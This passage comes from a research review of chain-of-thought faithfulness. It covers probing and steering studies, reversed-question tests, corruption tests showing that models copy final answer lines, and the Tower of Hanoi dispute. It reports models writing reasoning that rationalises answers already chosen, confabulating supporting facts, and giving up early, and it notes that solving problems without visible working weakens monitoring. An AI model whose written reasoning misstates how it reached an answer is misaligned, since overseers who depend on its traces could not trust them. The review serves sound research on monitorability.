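| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gained from reasoning (points) | Answers changed by removing it (%) | Answers changed by a false version (%) |
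|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10.4 to 11.8 | 2 to 14 | 52 to 78 |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1.4 to 2.6 | 0 to 2 | 10 to 38 |
| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | 7.4 to 11.2 | 10 to 52 | 16 to 54 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | −0.2 to 24.2 | 0 to 20 | 18 to 40 |

On the first two tasks, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began. This makes sense for questions that need no step-by-step reasoning, such as whether a soldier at Iwo Jima could have spoken into an iPhone. The probe did worst on logical deduction, where most of the models did better when they wrote out the steps.

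Reasoning may still change an answer that a probe can predict. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B had the highest AUC of any model, but it also gained the most from reasoning, 24 points. On the sports task, its AUC was 0.956, but removing the reasoning changed 52% of its answers. The activations may encode only a tentative answer, which the reasoning then confirms or overturns.

### Changing the answer by steering

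A probe shows that the activations predict the answer, but they might have no effect on it. To test for an effect, Cox and colleagues steered the models by adding w to the activations at one layer while the model wrote its reply:

new activation = old activation + α × w

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers raised the strength step by step on questions the model had answered correctly. As a control, they applied the same strengths in random directions at right angles to w.

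For every model and task, steering along w changed more answers than the random pushes did, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models. Strong random pushes changed up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if the model were guessing.

A grader model sorted the traces that led to the new, wrong answers into three main kinds:

- **Confabulation:** the trace contains a false premise, and the conclusion follows from it. On a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, a model that had answered correctly now wrote that Messi is a basketball player and changed its answer to fit.
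- **Non-entailment:** the premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. One trace noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" to be implausible.
- **Hallucination:** the trace contains a false premise, and the conclusion doesn't follow either.

In a sample of 200 traces, the grader labeled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as hallucination. It labeled the other five as sound, which must be wrong, since sound reasoning can't end in a wrong answer. When it graded the same traces again, 81.5% got the same label.

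More than half of the sample was therefore incoherent. Hallucinations also became more common as the steering got stronger, so many of them probably reflect damage to the model. The confabulations are better evidence that a trace can be written to support an answer already chosen, because a model that was merely damaged would be unlikely to invent exactly the false fact that its answer required.

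The steering continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have pushed the model directly to "yes" or "no" regardless of the trace. That would explain the non-entailment cases just as well as early commitment does. Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the steering before the answer line, but leave this for future work.

The results also may not carry over to reasoning models. In GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested, the probe was much less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and steering along w had little more effect than random steering. They suggest that more of the decision happens in the trace in such models.

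### Opposite questions with the same answer

Steering puts a model in a state it might never reach by itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues instead looked for post-hoc reasoning in replies to ordinary questions. They asked models pairs of opposite questions in separate conversations, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, so the correct answers are no and yes.

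Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times out of 200. In a trace for the first question, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. In a trace for the second, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Someone who read only one of these traces would have no reason to suspect that the model applied a different standard to the reversed question.

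The full test had 4,834 pairs and covered 15 models, with ten replies to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model was right on one question at least 50 percentage points more often than on the other.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5%.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

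| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking section | 0.04 |

The lowest rate represents only two pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their questions are still ambiguous, which could account for the smallest rates. Ambiguity had a large effect in earlier versions of the study, where the rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%.

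Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote reasoning for an answer it had already chosen slightly more often when the limit on its thinking went up from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. With the short limit, it had often declined to answer for lack of information, whereas with the long one it sometimes made up reasons for a "yes" or a "no".

A model that leans towards "no" may write its trace to fit that answer. But the wording of a question could also affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts could then lead to the answer in the normal way. In the median model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts. For example, a model might give the same film two different release dates. Differences in recall could explain these cases, but not the 18% of pairs that differed only in the argument. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that the model's activations before it began reasoning partly encoded the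 leaning, but they say they have not definitively established what causes what.

They found a related problem in hard maths. One question was to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, and gave the correct answer, n = 1. When shown this step in a new conversation, the same model judged it invalid.

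The trace doesn't contain the examination, so the model must have based its answer on something else. It may have remembered the answer or guessed it. Memory can't fully explain such shortcuts, because they also appeared on problems from a test held after the models' training data ended.

### Measuring whether the answer needed the trace

Arcuschin's method only works for questions that have an opposite. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, propose a measure called Necessity that works for any question, as long as the tester can see the probabilities the model gives to its answer. The model first writes a trace and an answer as usual. The tester then tells it not to reason and checks how probable the same answer is without the trace:

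Necessity = (log p with trace − log p without trace) ÷ −(log p with trace + log p without trace)

Suppose the log-probability of the answer is −0.1 with the trace and −4 without it, which means probabilities of about 90% and 2%. The score is then

(−0.1 + 4) ÷ (0.1 + 4) = 3.9 ÷ 4.1 = 0.95

With −0.1 and −0.12, or about 90% and 89%, it is

(−0.1 + 0.12) ÷ (0.1 + 0.12) = 0.02 ÷ 0.22 = 0.09

A score near 1 means the model needed the trace to reach its answer, and a score near 0 means it didn't. But the formula depends on the ratio of the two log-probabilities, so the score can mislead when the model is nearly certain of its answer with or without the trace. For example, log-probabilities of −0.001 with the trace and −0.01 without it give a score of 0.82, although the trace only raised the probability from 99.0% to 99.9%.

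Substantivity uses the same formula, but the tester swaps the trace for one of equal length about an unrelated task. A score near 0 means the content of the trace made no difference.

To test these measures, Liu and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, to have known faults. They used three kinds of puzzle, about rearranging binary strings, calculating dates and finding the largest island on a grid. A similar model had solved fewer than 20% of these without reasoning and more than 90% with it. Each version trained on 5,000 examples per puzzle:

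- The post-hoc version saw the correct answer in the prompt and learned to write the reasoning for it.
- The "internalized" version learned to write reasoning about a different puzzle and then give the correct answer to the one it was asked.
- A healthy version learned from ordinary traces.

Each measure detected the fault it was designed for. As training went on, Necessity fell in the post-hoc version relative to the healthy one, and Substantivity fell in the internalized version.

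The test was easy, though. Liu and colleagues measured Necessity in the post-hoc version by removing the reasoning but leaving the correct answer in the prompt. The model could copy that answer, so a low score was almost guaranteed. A model that commits to an answer early on its own has no answer in its prompt to copy, and may be harder to detect. The Substantivity test also suited the internalized version, which had learned to answer after reading unrelated reasoning.

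### Whether a model used reasoning it didn't need

A low Necessity score means that the model could have given its answer without the trace, but it doesn't show whether the model used the trace. A model that could answer the pens question outright might still take the 15 from its own line "5 × 3 = 15".

Cox and colleagues found that, on anachronisms, removing the reasoning changed at most 14% of any model's answers, but giving the models a false version changed 52 to 78%. The models rarely needed the reasoning, yet they often followed it when it was wrong. They may also have followed their own reasoning, which would then have influenced their answers, even if only by confirming them.

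Post-hoc reasoning can also be accurate. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) notes that reasoning can be faithful or unfaithful whether it comes before or after the decision. If a model decides on its answer because it notices the iPhone in the sentence about Iwo Jima, and then writes that iPhones did not exist in 1945, it has given its real reason after deciding.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports evidence that post-hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning tend to occur under different conditions. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they had a strong belief about the question, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely when the belief was weak. Researchers often treat an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning is post-hoc and therefore unfaithful, but a test that checks only for this would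 flag many of the wrong traces.

Interventions also may not reveal how a model normally behaves. Liu and colleagues point out that removing or replacing a trace can give a model input unlike anything in its training, and that this mismatch is greater for some model families than for others. A model trained to always write a thinking section might fail without one only because the input is unfamiliar. Its Necessity score would then be too high, making the trace look more important than it is. Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, which could cause the same problem, so some of the 52% of answers that changed on the sports task may have changed because the input was unfamiliar.

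Arcuschin's reversed questions avoid this doubt because nobody edits the prompt, the trace or the activations. But they only reveal a mismatch between two sets of replies, not when either answer became fixed. The evidence for early commitment is strongest for small models on easy yes-or-no questions, where several methods agree, and weakest for reasoning models on hard problems.

### Harder problems without written reasoning

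Recent models can solve much harder problems than earlier ones without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute gave models maths problems and did not let them show any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The institute's researchers, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

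In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Because the main aim of that training is better prediction, this ability is likely to keep growing even if no developer tries to increase it.

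This widens the range of questions on which GPT-6 Astra could have chosen its answer before writing the first step, though it doesn't prove that the model ignores the reasoning it does write. It also makes faithfulness tests harder to design. Liu and colleagues chose puzzles that a model with 4 billion parameters could rarely solve without reasoning, so that a healthy trace would be necessary. A stronger model may solve the same puzzles without reasoning, and its traces would then get low Necessity scores however good they were.

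## The final answer line in tests of whether reasoning matters

Corruption tests are faithfulness tests that put errors into part of a trace. If accuracy falls, the researcher concludes that the model was using that part, but it may include the answer line. In the well-formed pens trace, changing "60 ÷ 12 = 5" damages the working, while changing "The answer is 15" to "The answer is 16" damages only the conclusion. If the model answers 16 after the second change, the researcher learns that it used the answer line, but not whether it used the working.

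### The original tests

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic developed several tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected traces from a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, changed the traces, and asked the model for its answer again:

- **Truncation:** they cut the trace off after each sentence in turn.
- **Added mistakes:** they replaced one sentence with a wrong version and let the model rewrite everything after it.
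- **Filler:** they replaced the whole trace with dots.

In the truncation test, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Filler did not improve accuracy. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, which suggests that the larger model depended less on its traces.

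The researchers also noticed the problem with answer lines. In a fourth test, they reworded traces to see whether the exact phrasing mattered, but they never reworded a whole trace. They explain in a footnote that the model almost always states its answer in the last steps, so a complete rewording would trivially lead it to the same answer.

### Corrupting one third of a trace

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured how much the answer line affects such tests. Most of the experiments use the reference solutions to GSM8K problems as traces, and these end with a line such as "The answer is 24." Garcia divided each solution into thirds and corrupted every step in one of them by adding one to its numbers or swapping operations, such as plus for minus. The model then answered under five conditions:

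- **Baseline:** the trace is intact.
- **Prefix:** the errors are in the first third.
- **Middle:** the errors are in the middle third.
- **Suffix:** the errors are in the last third, which includes the answer line.
- **Question only:** there is no trace.

The question-only condition is a control. If the model doesn't need the trace, stable accuracy reveals nothing about which steps matter.

Garcia then removed the answer line and repeated the test. The table gives percent accuracy for Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters.

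| Condition | With answer line | Without answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| Prefix corrupted | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| Middle corrupted | 97.0 | 89.7 |
| Suffix corrupted | 21.0 | 92.0 |
| Question only | 6.0 | 6.0 |

With the final answer line present, corrupting the last third of the reasoning lowered the score by 76 points, and corrupting the rest did not lower it. Without the line, corrupting the last third lowered the score by only 4 points, and corrupting the middle third had the largest effect. A researcher who had only the results with the line might conclude that the model does its important reasoning at the end.

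The last third of a short solution may contain little besides the answer line, so removing the line may leave little to corrupt. That could explain part of the change, but it would support the same conclusion, because the 76 points would still have come from the line.

Garcia found the reverse pattern in 60 artificial problems whose traces name the important quantities at the start and never restate the answer at the end. On these, Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, scored 80.0% with an intact trace, 3.3% with the first third corrupted and 70.0% with the last third corrupted.

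Removing the final answer line can itself cause format failures. When Garcia replaced it with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen 2.5-7B gave its answer with the wrong sign on 94 of 100 questions. A more neutral sentence mostly fixed this, but accuracy with an intact trace was still only 27%, compared with about 60% when the answer line was present. Garcia therefore looked at the 76 questions that this model got right in both formats. On these, corrupting the last third of the trace lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and by 11 points without it.

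Garcia presents the GSM8K result as a re-run of the Anthropic protocol that reverses its conclusion, but the two designs differ. In Anthropic's added-mistakes test, the model rewrote the rest of the trace, so it could carry the mistake through to a new answer line. Garcia kept the rest of the trace fixed. The criticism applies to studies that also keep it fixed, and much less to the original.

### Sound reasoning with a wrong answer line

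To separate the two influences, Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer line independently:

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Right | 95 | 98.7 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 35.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 4.7 |

Corrupting the reasoning lowered accuracy by at most 5 points when the final answer line was right, but a wrong answer line lowered accuracy to 40% or less even when the reasoning was sound. The models still made some use of the reasoning, since sound steps corrected more than 30% of the answers that a wrong line would otherwise have made incorrect.

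The third row is what Garcia calls the conflicting-answer test. For example, the steps lead to 15, but the trace ends with "The answer is 16." Garcia ran this test on ten models. The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave the wrong answer from the last line and how often it gave the right one.

| Model | Followed the wrong line | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 63 | 28 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 47 | 0 |
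| Qwen 2.5-7B | 100 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 98 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 98 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73 | 27 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 6 | 93 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48 | 52 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1 | 94 |

The rows are not fully comparable, because Garcia used a stronger wording of the wrong line for some models. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the stronger wording 100% of the time and the milder one 59%. This model often added a minus sign to its answer, and Garcia counted −260 as following a line that gave 260 as the answer. Exact matching lowers the 100% to 30%. The model's accuracy was zero under either scoring rule, so the wrong line clearly prevented correct answers.

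The position of the wrong answer mattered too. When Garcia moved it from the end of the trace to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B gave that answer only 2% of the time. In a related test, a closing sentence with no answer in it never led to the wrong answer in 100 trials, so the ending alone wasn't enough to mislead a model.

On 150 commonsense questions with answers in words, Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong line 76% of the time, so the models were not just copying digits. It followed the wrong line 69% of the time when the steps came from its own correct traces. Training models to follow instructions doesn't seem to be the cause, because the version of Qwen 2.5-7B without that training followed the milder line 90% of the time, more often than the version with it.

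### Reading a trace and writing one

These results might suggest that the models settled on an answer early and did not need their reasoning. To test this, Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B write its own traces for 200 problems, stopped it after each step and asked for the answer. It was right 1.5% of the time before the first step, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the full trace.

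Garcia calculates an early commitment rate by dividing the accuracy after the first step by the accuracy at the end. The rate was about 4% for both this model and Qwen 2.5-7B. By this measure, the models rarely had the correct answer until they had written most of the working.

This is compatible with the conflicting-answer results because a model can need its reasoning to produce the answer line and still not recheck that reasoning when it reads a finished trace. While the model is writing, there is no answer line to copy, so it has to get the answer from the question and the steps so far. A finished trace already contains the line, and copying it is normally a sensible shortcut because it usually agrees with the steps above it.

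The early commitment rate counts only correct answers, so it would miss a model that immediately settled on a wrong answer. It also doesn't count answers that become fixed after the second or third step. The 7-billion-parameter model scored only 49% with a full trace, less than the smaller model, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability was lowering the scores.

A test can come closer to how a model normally writes by letting the model continue after its reasoning has been altered. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) describes such a test of nine reasoning models. The researchers changed a model's own trace at a fixed point and had the same model continue from there, so the model itself wrote any answer line that followed.

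### Small models that copy the last number

In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied the shortcut in even smaller models (1 to 3 billion parameters). Liu took GSM8K problems that each model had solved, edited the trace, added four hash signs to mark where the answer goes, and let the model fill in the answer. The table gives percent accuracy for the main versions of the trace.

| Trace | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
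|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Right steps, wrong final number | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Right steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Wrong steps, right final number | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |

The second and third rows show how copying the final number hurts accuracy. When the trace ended with a wrong number, the correct steps were almost useless. Cutting the trace off before the answer recovered 5 to 32 points, and about three-quarters of the recovered problems needed only one more calculation. The models could sometimes do that calculation, but not when they could copy a number instead. Gemma's 58% in the last row is less of an exception than it looks, because Gemma scored only 60.4% with an undamaged trace in this format.

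The models copied the last number much as a last-number parser would, but they did so more often when it was presented as an answer. When Liu added a wrong number after the correct answer, Qwen copied it 89% of the time if it followed "the answer is", 45% if it stood alone, and 21% if it followed the word "Note". Llama showed a similar pattern.

Liu also points out that when the models wrote their own traces, 91 to 96% of their wrong answers matched the last number in the reasoning. This is weaker evidence, because a model that made a mistake in its working and then gave the result as its answer would produce the same match.

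Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied the added wrong number much less often. Qwen2.5-7B did so 9.5% of the time, although Garcia found that the same model followed a wrong line at least 59% of the time with signs ignored. Much of this difference is probably because Liu left the correct answer in the trace before the wrong number, while Garcia replaced the correct line with the wrong one.

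### Scrambled traces

If models read a finished trace mainly for its result, the order of the steps should matter little. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, tested this with newer models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. One model wrote a trace, the researchers scrambled it, and the same or another model answered from the scrambled text. These are the results, in percent, for one of their eight pairings on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and on MATH-Hard:

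| Trace | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 11.8 |
| All words shuffled | 69.6 | 36.8 |
| Blocks of three words shuffled | 78.3 | 57.3 |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5 | 70.8 |
| Intact | 84.2 | 72.3 |

Shuffling the sentences lowered the score by about a point. Even the trace's words in random order worked much better than no trace, and keeping the words in groups of three recovered more than half of the remaining loss. Wikipedia passages on the same topic barely helped, so the benefit came from something specific to the traces.

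Copying from the answer line doesn't explain these results. When Wang and Wei deleted every sentence that stated an answer, accuracy fell by about half a point on one set of questions and did not measurably change on two others. When they cut traces from the end, accuracy fell steadily as they removed more, so the useful information was spread through the text.

Deleting an answer line and falsifying it test different things, so this result may not contradict Garcia and Liu. Qwen 2.5-3B also lost only one point when Garcia deleted the line. A model may not need the line but still follow a wrong one. However, when Wang and Wei replaced words from the correct option with words from an incorrect one, the model chose the incorrect option only 6 to 8% of the time. That is a milder change than ending the trace with a false answer, and their models are newer.

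Order may still matter while a model is writing its reasoning, because the traces in the shuffling tests were written in order, with one step building on another, and scrambled only afterwards. The results also depend on the task. In Liu's tests, small models kept 68 to 87% of a trace's benefit on school maths when its steps were shuffled, but only 21 to 44% on logic puzzles with letters as answers.

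### Where the effect fades

Garcia tested only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly on short school maths solutions with a fixed closing line. Within that range, larger models followed a wrong closing line far less often. With the milder wording, the rate was 59% for Qwen 2.5-7B, 6% for the 14-billion version and 1% for the 32-billion version. The largest model could answer 30% of the questions without a reasoning trace, but it followed the wrong line just as rarely on the rest.

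The effect on corruption tests persisted in larger models. For Qwen 2.5-14B, corrupting the last third of the reasoning lowered accuracy by 17 points with the answer line and by 2 without it. Garcia concludes that this effect also disappears at 32 billion parameters, but reports the corruption test for that model only without the line. This is weak evidence, because even the 3-billion-parameter model lost little accuracy without the line. The better evidence is that the 32-billion-parameter model answered every question correctly without the line and 94% correctly when the line was wrong.

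Factors other than size also matter. Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, kept perfect accuracy when Garcia corrupted the last third of the standard traces, but it followed the stronger wrong line 73% of the time. Garcia worked alone, and nobody has repeated the full set of tests, although the code and data are public. Liu's independent results support the main point for small models.

The effect of other kinds of error shrinks at different rates as models get larger. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) examines how errors in the middle of a trace spread as a model completes it, using 13 models of 3 billion to an assumed 1.5 trillion parameters. It reports that arithmetic errors reduced the small models' accuracy by 50 to 60% and the large models' accuracy by much less. Errors in converting units reduced even the largest models' accuracy by 20 to 30%.

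### Frontier models and the three controls

Garcia proposes three controls for any study that uses corruption to measure faithfulness:

1. Test the model on the question alone, to confirm that it needs the trace.
2. Record where the trace states its answer, and repeat the test with that statement removed.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately.

*Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini's 2026 study of eleven Claude and GPT models, reports that the written reasoning did not drive the answer in about a fifth of trials. Each model solved 30 problems, and Saffarini then made four damaged versions of each trace, for a total of 1,320 trials. Each version had a different flaw: a wrong calculation, a reversed piece of logic, a false fact or a missing step. Saffarini's companion paper, *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, explains that the model had to give two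 answers in each trial, one that followed the damaged reasoning and one worked out from scratch.

The answer from scratch partly serves as the first control, since it can show whether the model can solve the problem itself. But it isn't a true question-only test, because the model has just seen a trace. Neither of the other controls appears in the abstracts, which compare types of error rather than positions and don't specify whether the damaged traces kept their original answer lines. If they did, a model could keep its answer by copying it from the last line, and the trial would count as decorative reasoning. A frontier model might also keep its answer because it corrected the error.

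The headline figure is also hard to interpret because Saffarini gives an overall faithfulness rate of 56.1%, which leaves 44% of trials unfaithful or unclassified, about twice the one-fifth in the main claim. The faithfulness rate was 67 to 69% for the newest models and 35 to 42% for the smallest. Because the models were asked for an answer that follows the damaged reasoning, some of this difference may reflect how well they follow instructions. When Saffarini asked whether a damaged trace contained an error, the models found the error only 1.5% of the time without a hint and 4.1% with one.

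Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 large models by deleting one sentence of their reasoning at a time. On GSM8K, a deletion changed the answer 1.4% of the time for Kimi-K2.5, 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 87.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini. They conclude that o4-mini reasons in its traces and that Kimi uses its steps only as interchangeable scaffolding.

Kimi passes the first control, since its accuracy was 96% with reasoning and 2% without. But if its traces state the result more than once, Kimi can still copy the answer after any single sentence is deleted, so its low score is weak evidence about the steps. The score for o4-mini is surprisingly high, because school maths is easy for this model and it should usually be able to fill in a missing sentence or solve the problem again. The test format may have confused it, or the scoring program may have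 failed to read some of its replies.

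## Reasoning that runs too long: the Tower of Hanoi dispute

A model can run out of tokens before it answers, reach the right answer and then abandon it, or keep reasoning in its reply after its thinking section should have ended. A scoring program may mark all three wrong, although a higher token limit would help only in the first case. Researchers argued over this kind of ambiguity in 2025, after Apple published a study of reasoning models and the Tower of Hanoi.

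### The Apple experiment

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the solver moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, and then the N − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1 = 2ᴺ − 1

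so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, on this puzzle and three others. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. A single illegal move made the attempt wrong. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models.

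Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks and soon reached zero. The models' reasoning got longer as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse it began to get shorter, even though it was mostly far below the length limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that such models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond a certain level of complexity.

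### Whether the answer fits within the limit

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied the same month that the results mainly reflect the design of the experiment. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One objection is that long solutions don't fit within the token limit. Lawsen estimates that a move, written in a form such as [3, 0, 2], takes about 10 tokens:

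| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Fits within 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | Yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

A model with this limit could not list the moves for 15 disks, which would take about five times the tokens available. Even 12 disks may be too many, because thinking also counts toward the limit. The prompt required models to write the complete list whenever they explored a solution in their thinking, and writing the 12-disk list twice, once in the thinking and once in the answer, takes 81,900 tokens.

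But the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks, and the 8-disk list uses only 4% of the limit. Lawsen's original version seemed to explain this by assuming that a model writes out the whole list so far after every move. The total would then be

10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) = 5 × M × (M + 1)

which is 81,280 tokens for 7 disks. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this on large puzzles, and Lawsen dropped the assumption. Lawsen also corrected the stated number of tokens per move, which had been 5 although the formulas used 10.

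In the corrected reply, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, but argues that models stop early because they expect the list to be too long. As evidence, Lawsen cites a replication posted on Twitter, in which a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". A simulator would mark the unfinished list as a failure even if every move in it was correct.

### Impossible crossings and a short program

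Lawsen's strongest objection concerns another of the puzzles, River Crossing. Several actors and their agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues included these unsolvable puzzles and counted every attempt as a failure.

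Shojaee and colleagues later published the paper at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. In a revised version, they removed the impossible puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They note that most models were already failing at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, so the collapse still occurs without the impossible puzzles.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), which tested it only on solvable crossings. It had little trouble with two-person boats, including the three-pair puzzle, and it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves are legal. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how hard a crossing is.

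Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would print the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens, but gives no scores and says there were too few trials for a strong statistical test.

The program shows that a model knows the algorithm, but not that it can carry it out for hundreds of moves, which is where Shojaee and colleagues claim to have found the weakness. In their own test, models given the algorithm in the prompt still failed at about the same puzzle size, which also suggests that the difficulty is in execution. The two sides partly disagree about whether executing a known method counts as reasoning.

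### Errors early in the list

If the limit were the main problem, the moves should be correct until the model stops. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move usually came much earlier, within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with 10 disks and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with 8 disks.

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small model, with thinking off. The puzzle had 7 disks and needed 127 moves. The model made 22 correct moves and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with invalid moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63. The reply was not truncated, since it ended with a final claim.

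Other tests also make truncation an unlikely cause. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no reply reached it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around 8 disks. When they had two copies of the model take turns, the pair began to have trouble at 4 disks, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

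Small mistakes could explain a sudden collapse. If each move is correct with probability p, the probability of a perfect solution is

P(all moves correct) = p^M

If a model gets each move right with probability p = 0.99, it would solve 73% of 5-disk puzzles, 28% of 7-disk puzzles, 8% of 8-disk puzzles and almost no 10-disk puzzles. Its first mistake would come at move 100 on average. Accuracy falls steeply because the number of moves roughly doubles with each disk, even though the model is no worse at any single move. Asking for a few moves at a time wouldn't help much, because the model still has to get all of them right.

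*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports evidence for this explanation. The researchers asked models for the first moves of a 10-disk solution and varied how many they requested. They labeled the disks in random order so that a memorized solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the decline fitted their model of accumulating errors. They see this as evidence that the collapse isn't a failure of reasoning, although a good fit doesn't rule out other causes.

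Shojaee and colleagues reject a related explanation, that random token choice causes the errors. They set the temperature to zero, so that DeepSeek R1 always wrote its most likely token, and its accuracy collapsed at 8 disks. With normal sampling, it had solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but a model can still occasionally be wrong about which token should come next.

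### Models that give up

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tested Lawsen's idea that models stop because of an imagined limit. They gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks, all of which fit within the models' actual limits. A panel of grader models searched the traces for statements such as "exceeds my capacity". The researchers call giving up because of an imagined limit "context anxiety", and the table shows the share of each model's failures that it accounts for.

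| Model | Failures from giving up (%) | Other failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6 | 58.4 |
| o4-mini | 19.7 | 80.3 |
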